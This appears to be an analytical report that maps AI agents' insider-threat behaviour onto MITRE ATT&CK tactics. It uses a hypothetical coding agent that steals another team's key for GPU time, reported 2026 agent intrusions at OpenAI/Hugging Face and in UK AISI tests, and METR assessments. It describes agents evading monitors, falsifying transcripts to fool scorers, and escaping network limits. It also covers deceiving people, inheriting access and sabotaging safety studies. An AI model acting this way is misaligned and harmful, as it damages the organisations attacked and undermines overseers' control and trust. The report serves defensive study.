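A human intruder uses Discovery to learn what is on the network after getting in. An agent lists files and services for much the same reason at the start of almost any task. The analyst can look for searches unrelated to the task, such as when an agent that edits help pages asks where model weights are stored.

Even then, a wide search is weak evidence of a harmful goal. The people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered "over-thoroughness", or doing far more than a task requires, one of the most reliable signs that an autonomous AI was behind an attack. But inside an AI company, the harmless agents are AIs too, and many of them will also be too thorough.

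Lateral Movement is the second poor fit. A human intruder usually starts on an unimportant machine and has to move towards the valuable ones, leaving a login record at each step. MITRE's ATLAS lists likely destinations in a company that develops AI, including stores of finished models, experiment records and training pipelines. An AI agent can also move this way, and the login records would show it.

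An AI agent may not have to move from one system to another to act on both. Suppose one instance of a model maintains the company's website while another works on the training pipeline. If they share a goal, the website agent can leave a request that the pipeline agent carries out with its own valid permissions. The effect is the same as if the website agent had moved into the pipeline, but it never logs in there and nobody's permissions change.

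A rough calculation shows how a group of agents' combined access grows with the size of the group. Suppose a company has 40 systems and each agent has access to three of them, chosen at random. Any one agent then has a 3/40, or 7.5%, chance of being able to open a particular system. The chance that at least one of 20 agents can open it is 1 − 0.925^20, or about 79%. With 100 agents, it is above 99.9%. Real companies don't assign access at random, and they may limit their most sensitive systems to very few agents, which would make these figures much lower. The agents would also need some way to communicate to use their combined access.

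When a company runs many instances of one model, an empty lateral movement column may only mean that the right instance was already in place. An analyst who is used to outside attackers might find the empty column reassuring, because lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker in the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Only 54 of those accounts used AI for lateral movement, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

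ATT&CK has no obvious place for one agent acting on another's behalf. Bollinger and colleagues describe a model outside an organisation working with a copy of itself inside to extract information, and call this a form of lateral movement, but their table lists coordinated behaviour among instances under Command and Control. Either choice is defensible, so a company should add its own entry, perhaps called "delegation between instances", to the Lateral Movement column, because people will look there to find out how an agent reached a system. The evidence would be messages, shared files and task lists, matched by time with what the receiving agent did next.

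### Collection, command and control, and exfiltration

*MITRE partners build insider threat knowledge base* reports that human insiders routinely collect data in one place before stealing it. A folder full of unrelated confidential files is therefore a useful warning sign. MITRE's list of common targets in ATLAS includes software and model repositories, where a coding agent does its ordinary work.

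Bollinger and colleagues suggest asking whether authorised actions are "proportionate and appropriate for the assigned task". This test works well for Collection. An agent fixing one function may need to read fifty files in the same project, but reading five thousand files from the finance department would be hard to justify. Model weights are easier to judge, since few programming tasks require an agent to read all of them. In ATLAS, MITRE notes that attackers may use what they collect to prepare later operations, so an analyst shouldn't drop a Collection entry just because no data left the company.

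Command and Control largely loses its original purpose when the attacker is an AI insider. An outside attacker needs a channel to the machines they have taken over, but an AI insider is already on the company's machines and may have nobody outside to report to. The tactic still covers communication among instances, as on the message board in the Hugging Face incident, or between an instance and a copy elsewhere. Network logs can reveal a channel to the outside, but agents may coordinate internally through files and tools they share for their work.

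Exfiltration means the same thing for an AI agent as for a human insider, but the routes differ. The same press report lists removable media, email and cloud storage as common ways for human insiders to take data out. An agent can't physically carry removable media, so it would need a human accomplice for that route. It can use email and cloud storage itself if it has permission to access them.

The records needed to detect exfiltration depend on what the agent sends out. A terabyte of model weights is more than 300 million times the size of a three-kilobyte page describing a secret training method, so records of traffic volume might be enough to detect the weights leaving, but detecting the secret would require the content of the message.

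The parts of a rogue internal deployment, Greenblatt's top-ranked threat, fall under Resource Development (getting the machines), Execution (starting the copy) and Persistence (keeping it running). Someone who reads one column at a time could easily miss that they belong together. The deployment does not count as Exfiltration because it stays inside the company.

### Impact and work done badly

For a human intruder, the Impact tactic covers acts like locking a hospital's files for ransom or wiping its disks. An AI agent can do the same kinds of damage, and it shows up in the same records, such as logs of deleted files and stopped programs.

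The third poor fit is sabotage through assigned work. Suppose a company asks an agent to test whether a new model deceives people, and the agent deliberately designs an experiment too weak to find out. The agent uses only the files it is supposed to use and breaks no access rule. ATT&CK's Impact tactic covers harm to systems and data, but here the systems work, the data are genuine, and the harm is to the study.

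Other definitions come closer to covering this study. The ATLAS version of Impact includes processes that someone has altered but that still appear normal, whereas the study was weak from the beginning. Pistillo and colleagues use "sabotage" for tampering with a task or research as well as a system, which covers the study. But the examples of virtual sabotage they quote from CISA are ignoring IT procedures and deleting code, and a company can check for either without judging the quality of anyone's work.

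Lists of insider-threat behaviors written for humans have long covered some kinds of poor work. G-Research's matrix includes writing faulty programs to make colleagues look bad and an unexplained change in performance. A change can only be seen against an earlier period, so the second entry would not apply to a model that has held back effort on safety research since its first day.

Evidence of sabotage has to come from the agent's work, usually from many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of ordinary programming tasks and 70% of safety tasks that experts consider equally difficult. With 20 tasks of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 12 percentage points, so a 20-point gap could easily be chance. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to about 4 points, and a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Sabotage would still be only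 one possible explanation, because the experts may have misjudged the difficulty or the agent may be worse at safety research.

One bad study should therefore be recorded as a quality problem until there is something to compare it with. A company should also give sabotage through assigned work its own column, because the usual protections against Impact, such as backups, don't help with a badly designed experiment. If both kinds of harm share a column, good backups could make the company look well protected against sabotage when it isn't.

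### A coding agent and an unauthorised computing job

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Knowledge Base* has a useful format for coding a whole case. For each human insider, the contributing organisations submitted an ordered list of techniques and the data sources that revealed them. They also recorded facts about the person, such as whether the suspect was an administrator, worked from home or was on a performance improvement plan. For an AI agent, the model version, instance, task and permissions would replace these personal details.

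In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow program and allows it 50 GPU-hours, equivalent to using one GPU for 50 hours. The agent finds that a large search through possible settings would help but would take far more computing power than its allowance. An analyst, A, reviews what happened and labels each step with an ATT&CK tactic.

| Step | What the agent does | Record | Analyst A's code |
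| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lists the computing queues and reads their instructions | Cloud Service Enumeration; File Access | Discovery |
| 2 | Finds the evaluation team's access key in a shared file and copies it | File Access; the agent's transcript | Credential Access |
| 3 | Uses the key to reserve 400 GPU-hours from that team's allocation | User Account Authentication; reservation log | Privilege Escalation |
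| 4 | Runs the search on the reserved machines | Process Creation | Impact |
| 5 | Sets the search to restart every night | Scheduled Job Creation | Persistence |
| 6 | Leaves notes telling later instances how to continue the search | File Creation | Persistence |
| 7 | Delays the evaluation team's own work by nine hours | Queue log | Impact |

The agent mentions the search in its final summary, so none of its actions fall under the two tactics for hiding. Initial Access is also empty, as expected. Collection and Exfiltration are empty because the agent took only one key and sent nothing outside.

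Analyst A codes step 4 as Impact because ATT&CK lists Resource Hijacking, the use of a victim's computing power for the attacker's own purposes, under that tactic.

### How two analysts could disagree

Disagreements over which tactic an action belongs under also occur with ordinary cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how the criminal group Karakurt used AnyDesk, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely. The paper lists this technique under both Persistence and Command and Control, with a note under Persistence that ATT&CK has it under Command and Control. Both listings are accurate, since the program let the group keep its access and communicate with the machine. Without the note, a reader comparing totals by tactic would not know why the numbers differed from ATT&CK's.

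Suppose a colleague, B, codes the same computing job. B agrees with A about steps 2 and 5 and disagrees about the rest. B leaves out step 1 because listing the queues was part of the task. B codes step 3 as Resource Development because the agent obtained computing power, and step 4 as Execution because it ran a program. B considers the notes in step 6 a normal handover, and leaves out the delay in step 7 because the agent did not intend it.

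The two analysts agree on only two of the seven steps, and their totals suggest different incidents. A has two entries under Impact, as if the agent had set out to do damage. B has none, so the agent appears only to have taken some extra processors without permission. If the company later counts its incidents by tactic, the counts will depend on which analyst classified them.

A short written rule can settle this:

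1. Code a step only if it went beyond the task or the agent's permissions.
2. Base each code on a change that the records can prove. If a step made two changes, split it.
3. Put any suspected purpose in a separate field, marked as an assumption.
4. Code getting computing power as Resource Development and running a program on it as Execution. Add Impact only if someone else lost service or data.

| Step | Analyst A | Analyst B | Under the rule |
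| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Lists the queues | Discovery | No code | No code, because the task required it |
| 3. Reserves GPU-hours with the key | Privilege Escalation | Resource Development | Both, as two steps: using the key, then making the reservation |
| 4. Runs the search | Impact | Execution | Execution |
| 6. Leaves notes | Persistence | No code | Persistence of a plan, because the notes continue an unauthorised job |
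| 7. Delays the other team | Impact | No code | Impact, with the purpose marked as unknown |

Step 3 shows why splitting helps. The authentication log proves that the agent used permissions it had not been granted, and the reservation log proves that it obtained the processors. A and B had each coded only one of these changes.

ATT&CK's tactics describe aims, but this rule classifies a step by its effect, so it puts accidental and deliberate delays in the same column. Anyone who counts the entries under Impact has to check the purpose field before calling them attacks. Two analysts can also agree on a wrong code if they apply a bad rule in the same way. The company should have both analysts code a few old cases separately and revise the rule wherever they still disagree.

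Even a perfect set of tactic codes would not record the harm involved in this case. If the job had run an unmonitored copy of the agent's own model instead of a search through settings, every step could have kept the same tactic, but the company would have been dealing with a rogue internal deployment. The case record therefore needs another field for which harm on the company's list the steps caused or could have led to.

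## Applying the tactics to real incidents of 2026

The hypothetical computing job involved one agent and seven steps, while the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 1,200 communicating agents and several companies' systems, and originated in training runs two months earlier. The coding rule used for the hypothetical job still covers most of the attack, but a company would have to extend ATT&CK to cover the rest.

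### How the attack on Hugging Face unfolded

In ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking or the standing instructions and automated reviewer it uses in its products, according to its technical report of 26 August. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

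In May, before these evaluations, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplies software packages, and some agents reached the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to that service, and on 4 July their traffic took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the notes, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

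On 10 July an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. The next morning the same agent extracted production credentials from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Within 13 hours, agents had administrator-level or similarly deep access to several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

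Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents' message board held over 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The researchers could not determine why. The lockout therefore explains only part of the attack's decline.

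### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, a tool that uses an AI model to sort security alerts. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

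OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual account activity in its research systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its response, which suggested the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

There had been signs as early as late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June an alert led responders to the board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and evidence of administrator-level control. OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. They already had evidence of Persistence, Privilege Escalation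 and Impact, which are all familiar from ordinary break-ins, but they missed the coordination, and ATT&CK has no separate tactic for it.

The delay on 19 July was shorter. OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. But in that time agents read 956 stored secrets (including credentials for the monitoring tool), gained full control of an underlying machine, and created another administrator account.

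Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. In late August it was still delaying its next model, Astra, and the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### The incident, coded by tactic

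The table applies the rule from the computing job. "High" means that the label follows directly from the outcome, "medium" means that another column fits about as well or the aim is unclear, and "low" means that no column fits properly. Most dates and outcomes come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues support its account of the attack, but their remit did not cover events after 13 July, so the last two rows rely on OpenAI's account alone.

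| Date (2026) | Outcome | Tactic | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | OpenAI: an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Command and Control | Low: there was no outside attacker and no captured machine |
| 26 May | OpenAI: agents gained internet access that the company had not allowed | Privilege Escalation | Low: no account gained permissions |
| 26 June | OpenAI: agents gained administrator access to the package service and created two accounts | Privilege Escalation; Persistence | High |
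| 4 July | OpenAI: the service failed under the agents' traffic | Impact | High for the effect, which was apparently accidental |
| 8 July | OpenAI: agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Privilege Escalation; Command and Control | Low, as in May |
| 9 July | Modal, a cloud company: agents took over a customer's computing environment and later used it as a base | Initial Access; Resource Development | High |
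| 10 July | Hugging Face: an agent found 14 exposed user credentials and shared them | Credential Access | Medium: Reconnaissance also fits, since the data were public |
| 11 July, morning | Hugging Face: agents obtained production credentials | Credential Access | High |
| 11 July, afternoon | Hugging Face: an agent ran commands on a production server | Initial Access; Execution | High |
| 11 July, evening | Hugging Face: agents set up a channel for controlling the captured servers | Command and Control | High |
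| 11–12 July | Hugging Face: agents mapped the network and gained administrator-level access to further systems | Discovery; Lateral Movement; Privilege Escalation | High |
| 12–13 July | Hugging Face: agents copied out private test data and source code | Collection; Exfiltration | High |
| 13 July | Hugging Face: an agent proposed a malicious change to private code under an innocuous description | Stealth | Medium: the description misled, but the aim is unclear |
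| By 13 July | OpenAI: agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts | Defense Impairment | Medium: they meant to fool a test scorer |
| 19 July | OpenAI: agents gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 secrets | Privilege Escalation; Lateral Movement; Credential Access | High |
| 19 July | OpenAI: a different model used material from earlier agents to regain administrator access | Persistence | Low: one set of agents left the material and another used it |

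Fourteen of the fifteen tactics appear, and the other, Reconnaissance, is missing only because the search for exposed credentials was classified as Credential Access. This breadth is less impressive given that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, many of them trying different things at once.

How well the tactics fit depends on whose network a row describes. Against Hugging Face, the agents were ordinary outsiders, and most of the labels are well supported. Before anyone had identified the intruder, Hugging Face described it escalating access, harvesting credentials and moving laterally. At OpenAI, the agents started with working credentials from the company, so Initial Access is empty, as expected for an insider. All four low-confidence rows describe OpenAI's network.

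OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts may be correct, because the steps that set up a falsification stayed visible in the same transcript. Agents also held credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool on 19 July, but OpenAI does not report that they used the credentials against the tool. The incident therefore includes no clear case of agents disabling a security system.

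The two investigations also don't report several of the harms on the analyst's list, such as agents copying model weights or starting unmonitored copies of a model. The closest an agent came to sabotage was replacing a trusted piece of test software in a shared store with its own version, which OpenAI believes no other run used. The harm field for this case would read "hacking of outside organisations", which Greenblatt had ranked last.

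### Coordination and inherited access

ATT&CK describes what one attacker does, and that attacker may be a group of people. Here an analyst has to choose between coding the agents as a group and coding each one separately, and coding them separately hides much of what happened. On the evening of 11 July, one evaluation run read four files of results from the captured servers. Other agents had already posted the files publicly, so this run never touched Hugging Face's production machines and, if coded alone, would be recorded only as opening public files.

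The group had a structure that the table does not show. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents used agreed words to claim shared equipment or halt one another's actions. When one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for doing so. Coordination sometimes failed, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

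Command and Control is a poor label for this because the tactic assumes that one party controls the other's machine. These agents could refuse, and some ignored requests to stop. The record would be more useful if every row had two more fields, one for the instance that acted and one for whoever asked it to. An analyst could then code the group's actions as a single attack and still trace a stolen credential from the agent that found it to the agent that used it.

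Access also passed between agents that had no contact with each other. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Persistence normally means that an intruder keeps access for later use, but here a different model inherited it. A company responding to such an incident would therefore have to search for what the responsible runs left behind, as well as end those runs and withdraw the model. "Access inherited from another run" deserves its own entry in the Persistence column.

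OpenAI's rebuild of the package service on 6 July was an accidental, rough version of the test for whether a plan survives in stored notes or in a model's weights. The rebuild deleted the notes, but agents invented message boards again within two days. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent behind the main board did not know about another board that had appeared five hours earlier. At least two agents therefore had the idea separately, which suggests that it did not come from the notes. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first boards were in use, and it believes that training reinforced the habit. However, the new agents also faced similar tasks with similar tools, so the rebuild cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the situation.

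ATT&CK also has a tactic for getting into a network but none for getting out of a confined one, so the two rows on internet access are listed under Privilege Escalation as the closest fit. The Loss of Control matrix has an entry for evading containment that a company could use instead.

### Agents pursuing an assigned test

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had broken in to obtain the answers. Later investigations changed that account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already derived the correct flag but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. An analyst who relied on the July statement would have recorded the theft of answers in the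 purpose field, when most agents were looking for a way to get their cheating past the check they expected.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as any other task: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in.

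On this account, the agents were more like a salesperson who commits fraud to meet an unreachable target than a spy who joined the firm to harm it. This helps defenders, because the company sets the targets and can look for misconduct where they are unreachable. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its usual product instructions and tools could cut the rate at which models compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A model with a fixed hostile goal, the kind Google DeepMind plans against, might not respond as readily to these measures, although a scheming model could also behave well under them for its own reasons.

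The earlier assumption that an agent's goal comes from its task, leaving it little reason to prepare for anything else, does not account for all of these agents. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for others. They set up programs that would report on the scorer after they had submitted their work and shut down, when they could no longer benefit. Other agents drifted away from their tasks and collected credentials and access because the group might find them useful. Although the agents had separate assignments and nobody had given them a common aim, they developed one because they faced the same obstacle.

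Agents also took on goals from one another. One agent recognised that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An insider model built around each agent's assigned task would leave out such pressure. The analyst should instead assume that the task supplies the original goal and that other agents can change it.

### The UK tests, coded in the same way

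In early August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a second case, which took place between 25 and 28 July. Its researchers were running seven models on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' hacking filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all directed at real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The gap between these rates is hard to interpret because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and some later agents reused what an earlier one had left.

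| Outcome | Tactic | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent created fake identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code | Resource Development; Initial Access, attempted | High |
| When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless | Stealth | High |
| The agent sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code | Initial Access, attempted | High |
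| The agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to follow them | Execution, attempted | Medium: Initial Access also fits |
| An agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used | Persistence | Low: inherited access, as at OpenAI |

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. But the activity had started three days earlier, and the runs had no live monitoring.

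The incidents differ most clearly in whom the agents tried to fool. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool the automated scorer, while the agent in the UK tests tried to deceive people, so the Stealth label fits the UK case much more firmly. The UK agent's purpose is less certain, because AISI cannot say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

The UK case is the weaker of the two as evidence about insiders. AISI had allowed the agents internet access, none of them broke out of its test environment, and every target was outside the institute. The agents were therefore insiders only in the sense that AISI had given them a place to work from.

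### How far two incidents generalise

Stokel-Walker quotes two opposing interpretations in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the tests were flawed: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised, across models from several developers.

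Mitchell's reading fits the UK tests better, because nobody had told those agents what not to do online. OpenAI's agents had instructions that allowed them to use one specified flaw and said other approaches would fail, and they spent days trying to get round that limit. Hobbhahn's point about several developers is fair, but these two incidents are not independent evidence for it, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both and both were hacking tests with safeguards off.

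In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the attack and went to the authorities before OpenAI knew of its own role. The case therefore does not fit the suspicion, which Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators, that such disclosures are publicity for powerful products.

The two incidents show that current agents can carry out most of ATT&CK's tactics against real systems without anyone directing the attack. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, where agents have different instructions and mostly solvable tasks. They are also no guide to quiet sabotage, because both were discovered through noisy behaviour, such as odd traffic and account activity, that an agent spoiling a safety study would not have produced.

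Even a low rate might not be reassuring. Suppose 5% of agents would attack infrastructure under test conditions and the usual product safeguards cut this a hundredfold, to 0.05%. A company running 10,000 agents should still expect five of them to attack, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

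## Rating each tactic by capability, motive and opportunity

A coded incident records which tactics agents used on one occasion. A company planning its defences also needs to know how likely each tactic is on its own systems in the coming months. METR approached this in early 2026 with three questions that detectives ask about a suspect:

- **Means:** could the agent do it?
- **Motive:** might it try?
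- **Opportunity:** would it succeed, given the safeguards?

"Motive" here covers any tendency to try, whatever produces it, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether an AI has intentions.

An analyst who can estimate motive, capability and opportunity as probabilities can multiply them to find how often a tactic would succeed undetected. Suppose agents try to use a password nobody gave them on 1% of the tasks where they come across one, 80% of those attempts succeed, and the safeguards miss 10% of the successful ones. The rate is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0008, or eight undetected uses per 10,000 such tasks. A more capable model that always got in would raise the figure to ten. A monitor that missed 1% instead of 10% would cut the original figure to about one.

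Analysts have to estimate each number assuming the earlier conditions hold. For example, the safeguards' miss rate should come from agents that were trying and able to get in, since clumsy attempts are easier to catch. Analysts rarely have all three numbers, and METR gave its own answer in words.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

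METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR judged that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

In the evidence on capability, agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program or finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, all of which a robust rogue deployment would need.

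On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that wants to appear finished has a reason to fake a result or use someone else's password, but little reason to run an unmonitored copy of itself unless the extra computing power would help with the task.

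The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had seen these. The leading models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so METR considers defeating the monitors very hard for current models. That conclusion would not hold for a future model that could plan at length without writing anything down.

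METR disclosed the weaknesses of its process. A company could leave silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether others took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise details, and METR flagged this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its findings. Still, companies had more reason to remove embarrassing details than reassuring ones, so any bias probably makes the situation look better than it was.

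METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a second report on them. The nearest equivalent, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers one company and a different question, how much AI is speeding up its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

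*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments by outsiders with employee-like access, and detailed reports at least every quarter. On that schedule, at least two more reports would have followed METR's spring findings by now.

### A catalogue of 44 incidents

Some of METR's evidence on motive is public. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, drawn from three sources, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

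| Source | Incidents | How they reached the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tests of models that companies shared | 18 | METR picked the most interesting, having found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for them; 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

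METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a test environment. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

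Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, so it grades its own conduct in those cases.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

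These counts can't be read as rates, because companies may write up some kinds of incident more often than others. The 25 incidents are 57% of the catalogue, but the share of overreaching agents that deceive anyone could be much lower. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases of overreach involve deception, and companies write up half of those, because they are interesting, and 5% of the rest. The public record would then contain 50 deceptive cases and 45 others, so deception would appear in 53% of the published cases when the true share is 10%.

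Selection can also hide the worst behaviour. An agent that erased the evidence would leave nothing to catalogue, so the absence of such cases is weaker reassurance than it seems. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Readers also cannot use the list to compare companies, because Anthropic supplies 21 of the 24 public incidents and may simply publish more detail than its rivals.

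How hard a company searches also matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Neither figure is the rate for an ordinary coding agent, because the first search concentrated on hacking tests where Claude might have had internet access, and the second covered a great deal of work where such an incident could hardly happen.

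The fourth case happened in January 2026, before METR's assessment began, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. A rating of motive can therefore be wrong because of an incident that has already happened but that nobody has identified yet.

METR has since called for companies to track incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Until companies track incidents this way, the catalogue is most useful for showing that a behaviour can occur, because hand-picked cases, however many, can't show how often it does. One well-documented case is enough to move a technique from "theoretical" to "observed".

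### How capability ratings age

The Loss of Control matrix, published in spring 2026, rated agents' ability to break into other machines as only "partial". Tests by AISI show that such a rating can quickly go out of date.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. A complete attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. By the middle of the year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

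On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network whose design had gone through a security review. AISI did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

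The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the agents a head start. AISI has said that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The result is therefore strong evidence of capability but provides little evidence about opportunity. The head start matters less for an insider than for an outside attacker, because the company has already given the insider an account.

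Twelve successes in 12 attempts also leave some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20. All 12 runs took place on one network, so they provide little evidence of how much success rates vary between networks.

The table compares three of the spring labels with this result.

| Technique, rated "partial" in spring | Reason for the rating | After December |
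| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking over other organisations' computers | Models had failed at complex attacks with several stages | The reason no longer holds |
| Spreading from machine to machine | Models struggled to run code on remote machines unaided | Part of the reason no longer holds, but breaking into a network is not the same as writing a program that spreads itself |
| Escaping containment | No evidence that models could defeat layered defences | Needs a new test, because Zero Energy had no active defenders |

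Changing every label to "full" would also be a mistake. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". So the model that beat Zero Energy 11 times failed completely against some other targets. A useful label would give the model, the date and the kind of target as well as the technique.

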